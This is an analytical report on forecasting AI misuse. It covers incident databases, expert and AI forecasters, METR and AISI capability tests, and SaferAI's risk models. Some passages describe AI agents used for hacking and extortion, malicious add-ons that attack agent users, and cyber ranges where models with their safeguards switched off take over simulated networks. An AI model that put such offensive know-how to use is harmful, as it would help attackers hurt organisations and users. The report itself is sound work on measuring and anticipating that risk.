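AI incident databases contain thousands of cases, and adding release dates to even a few hundred would narrow the intervals considerably. By the spring of 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218, according to Mengesha and colleagues. In an example from Akaishi and colleagues, 10 relapses in 20 patient-years and 50 in 100 both give a rate of 0.5 a year, but the interval narrows from 0.24–0.92 to 0.37–0.66 with the larger sample.

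Many entries in incident databases lack the details needed to calculate a lag. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases. The 1,143 from the OECD's monitor had full dates, but the other 188 generally had only a year, which isn't enough to distinguish a lag of a week from one of ten months. For AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that incident databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. A researcher may therefore know which company's agent was involved but not which feature the attacker exploited.

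Some entries also describe the same event. The OECD's software groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an old incident can appear as a new one. Combining databases creates more duplicates, because several may contain the same incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) did not remove such duplicates before its analysis. Extra reports of the same abuse do little harm to a survival analysis if the researcher keeps only the earliest one, but they do real harm if a duplicate is mistaken for the abuse of a second feature.

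Reporting bias is harder to fix. Databases built on news coverage favour large companies, as Allmendinger and colleagues warn, so a small company's feature may look like a long-lived censored case only because no journalist reported the abuse. The bias also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that more public attention produces more reports, while incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The first effect makes lags seem shorter, and the second makes them seem longer. Companies' own reports also mix prevented harms with harms that may have occurred.

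Deliberate abuse is particularly hard to count. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether several harms were becoming more common relative to people's exposure to them, but could not do so for cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

The same researchers had more success with self-driving cars, for which American regulators require crash reports. Recorded incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but by their estimate the distance driven more than tripled, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. A forecaster of abuse needs a similar measure of use. Counting feature-months gives each month of Zoom's quiet years the same weight as March 2020, when its use jumped. Dividing by user-months instead would show how much of a long delay was due to a lack of people to attack.

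Databases could also help researchers find the missing quiet features if the search began with a list of products. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* started with 264 AI companies and could link incidents to only 47 of them. Those incidents include accidents as well as abuse, and the other 217 companies may have had problems that never made the news. But a list of famous abuses would leave out companies like these. Researchers could turn some of their features into censored cases by recording when each one launched and checking forums and company reports for abuse.

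## How well have experts and forecasting crowds predicted misuse?

Experts have often named a kind of misuse before it became common, but they have seldom said when it would arrive. Several of the abuses they named came later than they expected. Forecasts with a probability and a deadline are easier to check. So far, forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve and overestimated how much it would help beginners with laboratory work. AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals, at least on short-term questions.

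### Three attempts to foresee new crimes

Between October 2002 and February 2003, Britain's Home Office asked 48 experts how criminals would misuse the internet over the next few years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously and then comment on and rate one another's answers (Morris, 2004, *The future of netcrime now*). The experts came mainly from computer security, law enforcement and universities. The organisers considered inviting hackers too, but couldn't see how to verify their expertise.

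The experts named 101 criminal threats and 137 technologies that criminals might exploit. They then rated how serious each would be in three to five years compared with the time of the survey, from 1 (highly significant) to 5 (insignificant). Their predictions should therefore be judged only on what had happened by early 2008.

The panel saw a fairly high threat (2.05) from criminals using stolen identities to defraud online government services such as tax credits. In December 2005 the British tax authority closed its tax credits website because criminals had used government employees' identities to make claims. The panel was also right to worry little about hackers stealing music and films from home computers (3.13).

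The panel's timing was worse for attacks on mobile phones (2.08) and on home devices such as television set-top boxes (2.35). Early phone worms such as Cabir appeared in 2004, but the first mass attack through Google's app store came in March 2011, three years after the deadline. The Mirai malware hijacked internet-connected devices in 2016. The panel's reasoning about phones was better. Morris reports the view that virus writers would take an interest once many devices shared an operating system, as many phones later did with Android.

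Extortion by threatening to corrupt a victim's data, the threat closest to ransomware, scored only 2.69, compared with an average of 2.34 for all criminal threats. Ransomware became a mass crime after CryptoLocker appeared in 2013, so the low rating was reasonable for the years up to 2008 but would have badly misled anyone still relying on it in 2013.

The list had 101 threats, so some were bound to come true. The panel gave no probabilities, and only 5% of its ratings fell in the two lowest categories. Morris concedes that no threat stood out as particularly highly rated. Some of the offences listed as future threats reached court while the survey was still running.

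*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was a broader study. It presented the conclusions of specialists in AI, drones, computer security and counterterrorism who had met in Oxford in February 2017, a year before it was published. It covered only technologies that existed or seemed plausible within five years, so February 2023 is a fair deadline for its predictions.

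"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a February 2018 report, predicted that attackers would impersonate people with synthetic speech within five years. The first reported fraud with a cloned voice followed in March 2019. The report also predicted automated hacking. According to Anthropic, criminals and a state-backed group used its AI agent for this in 2025, more than two years after the five-year period ended.

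Brundage and colleagues were right that people would misuse manipulated video, but their executive summary lists it as a political threat, alongside propaganda and surveillance. Deepfakes at the time were overwhelmingly pornographic. A government that prepared for fake speeches by politicians would have done little for most victims.

Two of the physical threats that Brundage and colleagues described, swarms of thousands of tiny drones and attackers crashing driverless cars, had not materialised by 2023 as far as is publicly known. It would be unfair to call these failed predictions, because they were attacks to expect if defences didn't improve, and the paper gave no probabilities. For the same reasons, almost no outcome could have proved them wrong.

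In February 2019, 31 people from universities, companies and public bodies such as the police spent two days at University College London ranking crimes that AI might make possible. Working in small groups, they sorted the crimes on four scales: harm to victims, profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers combined the averages like this:

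severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping it) and (harm + profit)

A crime therefore ranked high only if it was both likely to succeed and damaging. The results, published in 2020, give a total of 18 kinds of crime but describe 20. Fake audio and video of real people ranked highest, and forged art and music ranked lowest. The participants looked up to 15 years ahead, so their forecasts run to 2034.

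Their top choice was a good one, since the cloned-voice fraud against a British energy company happened the month after the workshop. The organisers also expected interactive impersonation to follow, as it did in the video-call fraud against Arup in early 2024. Driverless vehicles used as weapons also ranked among the six most serious threats, but there is no known case yet.

The workshop's biggest mistake was underrating crimes against individuals. Participants gave AI-assisted stalking a low rating for harm because it targets one person at a time and seemed impossible to scale up. Fake nudes had no separate category, although deepfake pornography was already common. Grok's users later showed that abuse of individuals can reach an enormous scale when each attack takes one short request. News that broke during the workshop, apparently about OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, also made participants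 more confident that AI-written fake news was achievable. But nine months later, OpenAI had found no misuse of that model.

| Prediction | Made | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity fraud against online government services | Winter 2002–03 | Early 2008 | Tax credits website closed, December 2005 |
| Attacks on mobile phones | Winter 2002–03 | Early 2008 | First worms 2004, mass attack on Android Market March 2011 |
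| Attacks on home devices | Winter 2002–03 | Early 2008 | Mirai, 2016 |
| Impersonation with synthetic speech | February 2018 | February 2023 | First reported fraud, March 2019 |
| Automated hacking | February 2018 | February 2023 | Attacks with Claude Code, July and September 2025 |
| Attacks that crash driverless cars | February 2018 | February 2023 | No known case by the deadline |
| Interactive impersonation by video | February 2019 | 2034 | Arup fraud, early 2024 |
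| Driverless vehicles as weapons | February 2019 | 2034 | No known case yet |

These eight predictions aren't a random sample, so the percentage that were correct would mean little. In three of them, the experts named the right kind of abuse, but the large-scale or best-documented cases came at least two years after the deadline.

People who score their own predictions tend to overlook the difference between predicting what will happen and predicting when. A contributor to a list of ten security predictions from 2000 later gave it a score of "at least 90%" in a post for CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, but acknowledged that two of the ten had taken longer than expected to come true. For a company deciding how many people to hire for its fraud team this year, a prediction that comes true several years late is almost as unhelpful as a wrong one.

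Long-range studies can also become outdated quickly. Another British government project of the same period tried to look 15 years ahead. The official *cyber trust review* records the criticism that the project's findings were fixed in 2003, a year too early to include the shift from hacking famous targets for prestige to hacking in secret. The Home Office panel came closer, giving a rating of 2.00 to criminals taking over home computers and using them to attack others.

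### How to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

In December 2025 the American research organisation RAND asked its forecasting crowd whether an AI-enabled cyberattack attributed to a state would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The crowd of 67 people gave a final forecast of 4% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption*, 2025), and RAND resolved the question as no. The crowd's Brier score was 0.04², or 0.0016, which is close to the perfect score of 0. If the attack had happened, the score would have been 0.96², or about 0.92.

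A single good score is weak evidence of forecasting skill. If the true chance had been 20%, a forecast of 4% would still have scored 0.0016 four times out of five. The 4% was also the last forecast before the question closed, when hardly any time was left for an attack. The crowd's forecast in December, with six months left, would be a harder test of its judgement.

The answer also depended heavily on the question's wording. Some conditions were loose. AI-written phishing emails were enough to make an attack "AI-enabled", and a two-hour outage could count as disruption. But an attack had to meet every condition, and a government, a major technology or security company, or a similar authority had to attribute it to a state. Espionage without disruption, attacks by ordinary criminals, and attacks outside 19 listed countries didn't count.

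Four real events show how easily a serious attack could fail to qualify. All four fell outside the question's dates, so the table shows only whether they would have met the other conditions.

| Event | AI played a substantial part | Attributed to a state | Disrupted infrastructure in a listed country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure, 2024 | Not established | Yes | No, Ukraine isn't listed |
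| Extortion of 17 organisations with Claude Code, 2025 | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Espionage with Claude Code, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | No known disruption |
| Breach of the European Commission, October 2026 | Reportedly | Not established | Doubtful, as neither the EU nor Belgium is listed |

The attribution also had to come before 1 July, and investigators can take months to identify an attacker. A forecaster who thought AI-assisted disruption was 40% likely, but saw only a 10% chance of anyone blaming a state in time, would also have answered 4%. So we can't conclude from the crowd's low forecast that it considered AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure unlikely, or from the outcome that such attacks were rare.

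### Too slow on progress, too high on practical help

A laboratory trial offered a cleaner test because it produced a number that forecasters could try to predict. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site randomly divided 153 beginners into two groups and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks in molecular biology. One group could use the internet but not language models, and the other could use both, including some models with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. Reconstructing a dangerous virus would require similar skills.

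In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the share of each group that would complete all three tasks. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

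| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to five of 76 people without language models and four of 77 with them, so the trial found no significant difference. With so few successes, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the exact 95% interval for the group with language models is about 1% to 13%, which is far below the median forecast of 27% and also below the superforecasters' 16%. For the group without language models, the median forecast of 12% is within the range expected from chance.

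The superforecasters came closest overall, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, did worst. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the measure. The superforecasters expected language models to double the success rate, while the virologists expected them to raise it by only a third. The virologists' main error was to overestimate how many beginners would succeed at all.

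Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the speed of AI progress. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's analysis, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

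Both groups were most surprised by the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Treated as answers to a yes-or-no question, these forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

These results are compatible with those of the laboratory trial. A model can answer exam questions much better than forecasters expected and still be little help to a beginner trying to keep cells alive for weeks. Forecasters who respond to underestimating test scores by raising every estimate of misuse could therefore overestimate that help even more. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and far stronger ones have come out since. Even after seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of the group with language models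 to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those numbers could be too low, because the forecasters have underestimated AI progress before.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these short-term questions was almost unrelated to forecasters' views on long-term risks, so it doesn't show whose long-term fears are justified.

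### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel on AI. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked experts to forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and if it was rapid. The table compares their median answers, published in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, with two simple extensions of the trend from 2022 to 2025, when reported losses doubled to almost $21 billion.

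| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Same growth in dollars | Same growth in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $25 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $32 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $42 billion | $87 billion |

The forecasts that assume slow AI progress stay close to the straight-line trend. Those that assume rapid progress start above both trends, but by 2031 they are well below the trend of steady percentage growth. The experts therefore expected rapid AI progress to raise losses soon, but they still expected percentage growth to slow later. However, they gave a one in four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if AI progress was rapid.

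The FBI usually publishes each year's total the following spring, so the forecasts for 2026, 2028 and 2031 can be checked in 2027, 2029 and 2032. However, it won't yet be clear in 2027 which of the two forecasts for 2026 applies, because that depends on how far AI has come by 2030. A 2026 total of $25 billion would match the slow-progress forecast exactly, but if progress turned out to be rapid, the forecast that applied would be off by $6 billion. Even an accurate forecast wouldn't show how much of the loss was due to AI.

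### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make such forecasts. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 but only −1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer 2026 round they scored −0.26, a gap that chance could easily explain (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026).

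Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in the spring. Expanding the bot team to all 274 bots didn't help. That team scored −12.08, so combining forecasts works only if most of them are reasonably good.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute used a statistical method to compare them with newer AI forecasts on different questions.

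Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating normally improve accuracy. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also cited the professionals' large lead at Metaculus as evidence that people were still ahead. The 2026 rounds, which used fresh human forecasts, have since removed most of that support.

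Another of its objections is that one older model, GPT-4.5, may have done little more than copy the prediction-market prices it had been shown, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. This objection matters more for predicting misuse, because a company that wants a forecast for an unannounced feature has no market price to give the system.

However, AI systems are good at finding past cases and working out base rates. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do a week of a human forecaster's research in half an hour. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but had argued a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

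The published scores don't separate questions about misuse from other questions. Most of the evidence comes from questions settled within a few months, so it is more relevant to a forecast for the first three months after a launch than to one for the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* doubts how well the AI systems handle long-term or very unusual events, and some new kinds of abuse are very unusual. But it also describes a forecast that took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, a company could ask about one feature under a dozen definitions of abuse and see how much the answer depends on the wording.

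## Can capability tests and risk models anticipate misuse of AI agents?

Capability tests can give a rough date by which AI agents will be able to do a particular job, and risk models can estimate how much damage criminals could do with that ability. Neither predicts when criminals will start using it. Extrapolations from tests have also predicted slower progress in hacking than occurred, and one of the first systematic models of AI-assisted cybercrime relied on nine experts and a language model simulating five more.

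### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person takes, and the model itself may need only minutes.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models that November, on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the wait for any longer task is:

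months = doubling time × log₂(task length / current horizon)

A job that would take a skilled person 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks, is four times as long as a 27-hour job, or two doublings. Two doublings take 7.2 months, so public models would complete half of such jobs by late June 2027.

That date depends on the doubling time and the starting horizon. The horizon doubled only about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and a return to that pace would roughly double the wait. The starting horizon is even less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or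 too low by a factor of 2.3.

| Assumption | Wait for a 108-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 27 hours now, doubling every 7 months | 14 months |
| Really 62 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 3 months |
| Really 12 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 12 months |

Doublings in task length also differ in difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed the easy range by March 2025, so it can't explain how quickly they have improved recently. But there could be another easy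 range, or a hard one, between 27 and 108 hours.

Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would only predict when agents will gain an ability, not when people will abuse it. A lot of abuse doesn't require long tasks. The attackers on ClawHub uploaded existing malware, and Grok's users typed one short request. People can also split a long attack into shorter jobs and make the difficult decisions themselves. By September 2025, attackers had used Claude Code against dozens of organisations, only six months after the best horizon was about an hour. A forecaster who was waiting for agents that could work alone for days would have predicted those attacks much too late.

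METR's 50% success standard doesn't match what criminals need, either. Someone who can cheaply attack thousands of companies might do well with a 2% success rate, while a spy who gets one attempt before the target is alerted would want a rate far above 50%.

If the developer's safeguards work, criminals will have to wait longer, until a comparable unguarded model is available. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, cites the institute's July 2026 estimate that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the same gap applied to METR's tasks, an unguarded model with a 108-hour horizon would arrive 11 to 14 months after November 2026. Criminals would then still have to find a use for it.

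### Tests of hacking ability

Researchers have applied METR's method to hacking, and the results have repeatedly exceeded their forecasts. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, July 2025) estimated that the best models completed half of the tasks that take an expert six minutes, and that this task length doubled about every five months. At that pace, the length would have reached roughly an hour by December 2026. But the safety firm Lyptus Research measured about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released much earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, since Peters called the work a rough research note and Lyptus had help from ten professional security experts.

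AISI has repeatedly had to revise its estimate of how fast AI cyber capability is growing. It measures the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and three months later it revised that to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. An eightfold increase would take two years at the first rate and 14 months at the second. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

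AISI's test could no longer measure those models properly. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had also limited how much text a model could process on each task, to keep results comparable over the years. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon, so forecasters lack the latest points they need to extend the trend.

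AISI therefore relies more on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In the spring of 2026, a version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. That network was small and undefended, and the models started with access to it. The range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has stronger security and no planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

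AI has also made beginners more capable at hacking. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that in 2025, novices and even technical people with some security background found a set of hacking challenges very difficult, despite having eight hours and using the best models of that August as chatbots. People with no security expertise can now solve all of those challenges by using an agent. The models changed as well as the way people use them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from switching from chatbots to agents. RAND adds that tests of attacking alone don't measure any help AI gives defenders.

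AISI cautions that its measurements don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well these skills would work against real, defended systems. The attacks of autumn 2026 are another reason not to use the measurements to predict dates. Those attackers relied on cheap access to AI and on known weaknesses, so the best model's abilities were a poor guide to when the attacks would begin.

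### How SaferAI builds a risk model

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has tried to connect test scores to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the six-step method.

They begin by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cybercrime, their lists allowed 560 combinations, which they cut to nine by favouring attacks that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. In one scenario, a criminal group rated in the middle of a five-step skill scale attacks a small company with ransomware, locking its files and threatening to publish them.

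Next they break each scenario into quantities that somebody could estimate:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of succeeding at each of several stages, such as getting into the network and moving through it. SaferAI takes the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and includes a stage only if failing there would stop the attack.

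The third step is to estimate every quantity for a world without useful AI. These base rates come from incident reports, police and government figures, and security companies' data, which mostly date from before criminals widely used AI. An outside expert reviews each scenario. To test whether such reviews catch errors, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

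For the fourth step, SaferAI picked tests that indicate what a model can do. It used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. It ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and selected five from each.

The fifth step turns test results into estimates of uplift, meaning how much a tool raises an attacker's success, speed or scale. SaferAI asks experts to estimate each quantity, assuming that a given task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. The ransomware scenario had ten uncertain quantities and five levels of model ability, so each expert made 50 estimates per round.

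Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to estimate yearly damage. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals. Each repetition uses only one expert's values so that the expert's optimism or pessimism carries through the whole estimate.

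An invented example shows how modest changes multiply.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Chance of getting in | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of moving through the network | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Chance of locking the files | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
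| Successful attacks per year | 200 | 540 | 2.7 |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $119 million | 3.0 |

No single quantity rises by more than a quarter, but the expected damage triples.

### What the models estimated

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed, which was enough for only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

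The AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personalised emails. Models able to complete every task in both tests would raise the damage significantly further. None of the four main quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more.

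In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell when attackers got AI, which is slightly odd. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but skilled attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, and cutting off a range's long upper tail lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. At least part of the fall is therefore an artefact of the narrower ranges.

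SaferAI compared its simulated experts with human experts on the small-company scenario. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so two quantities that are each 70% too low make the total about one-eleventh of what it should be. In the full model, the increase in risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some places more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones.

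Nobody knows whether the simulated or the human experts were closer to the truth. The simulated experts made some plain mistakes, such as estimating less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although SaferAI had told them the model could do both. But one human expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The AI they call "current", which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, is also more than a year out of date.

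### Where the estimates can go wrong

The weakest step is inferring real-world success from a test score. Nobody has data on how much more often a gang succeeds when its AI can solve a particular test problem, so experts have to guess. Neither test covers social engineering (tricking people), though several of the scenarios begin with it. The same score can also mean different things in different products, because a chatbot and an agent may give a beginner very different amounts of help.

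SaferAI also assumes that every attacker has full use of the AI with its safeguards removed, and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions raise the estimate. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the extra damage by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which a company could estimate for its own product. If safeguards stopped four out of five attackers from getting any help, a fifth of the extra damage would remain.

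Multiplying the probabilities of each stage of an attack works only if each probability assumes that the attacker has already passed the earlier stages. SaferAI asks for estimates of this kind, but they are hard to make in one's head. Suppose an attack has five stages, and half of all companies are weakly defended while the rest are well defended. An attacker has a 90% chance of passing each stage at a weakly defended company and a 10% chance at a well-defended one. The average chance at each stage is 50%, and an expert who multiplied that average across all five stages would get an overall chance of about 3%. The true figure is about 30%, because attackers who pass the first stage are mostly inside weakly defended companies, where they will probably pass the rest.

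SaferAI's models also estimate the number of attackers separately from their success. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more people will presumably try it, so the models' figures are probably too low for abuse that spreads by imitation.

Nine experts is a small sample when opinions differ this much. If eight experts expected damage to double and the ninth expected it to rise fiftyfold, the median answer would be a doubling, but the ninth expert would pull the average up to about a sevenfold increase. Something similar seems to have happened in the ransomware model, where the average increase was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's, as one would hope, but others hardly did.

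The method is even harder to apply to new kinds of abuse, because it multiplies a base rate, and a crime that has never happened has a base rate of zero. All nine scenarios involve criminals using AI to attack outsiders, and none covers attacks on the people who use an agent. The malicious add-ons on ClawHub were an attack of this kind, and one of the fastest large-scale abuses on record. Murray and colleagues accept a bias towards familiar crimes because they expect new ones to be a small part of the total over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for national crime figures, but much less so for a company launching a product that nobody has yet had a chance to attack.

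### Conditional forecasts for biology

Experts can also estimate the final risk without breaking it into stages. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then repeated the estimate assuming AI had reached certain levels of performance, with and without safeguards.

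| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against jailbreaking and compulsory screening of customers and orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

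Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to tests that the institute ran with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The forecasters were wrong about the timing by at least five years, but their estimate of the risk once AI matched the virologists could still be right. This is an advantage of conditional forecasts, provided that people switch to the new estimate when the condition is met.

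Anyone who still quotes 0.3% is ignoring that change. The overall estimate should be the average of the risk if AI passes the test and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If the risk is 1.5% when AI passes and at least zero when it doesn't, an overall estimate of 0.3% implies at most a 20% chance of passing. Group medians don't have to follow this rule exactly, but the experts clearly didn't expect AI to pass so soon.

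The 1.5% estimate may also be too high. The experts gave similar risk estimates for AI that could pass the virology test and AI that could enable half of non-experts to make a virus. AI has passed the test, but in Active Site's laboratory trial, beginners with mid-2025 models did no better than those without them, so the second ability may still be far off. If a model can pass the test without giving beginners much practical help, passing is weaker evidence of danger than the experts assumed. The same gap between scores and real success weakens SaferAI's models.

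The institute's study had more experts than SaferAI's and avoided the errors that come from multiplying the probabilities of separate stages, but it can't show where an attack is most likely to fail. It is also nearly impossible to check. Ten years without such an epidemic would hardly help distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%, because the probability of such a decade would be 97% in the first case and 86% in the second.

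### Can a size become a date?

A company preparing a launch could object that these models estimate the size of a risk but not when it will occur. SaferAI's figure is the expected damage in a year at a fixed level of AI ability, and the calculation doesn't predict when that year will begin.

The best reply is that a waiting time can be calculated from the rates in the models. In the invented ransomware example, criminals with AI carry out 540 successful attacks a year, so they would reach 1,000 victims in about 22 months, compared with five years without AI. A forecaster could also combine the two methods in this section, using the trend in test scores to estimate when models will reach a certain ability and the risk model to estimate how quickly victims would accumulate after that.

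This reply only partly works, because SaferAI assumes that all the attackers in a scenario already make full use of AI. The 22 months therefore leave out the time criminals take to notice a tool, get access to it and fit it into their business. In the recorded cases, that time and the wait for enough users made up most of the long delays. If the other numbers are right, a risk model gives roughly the shortest plausible delay before large-scale abuse, and the forecaster has to use past cases to estimate the remaining delay.

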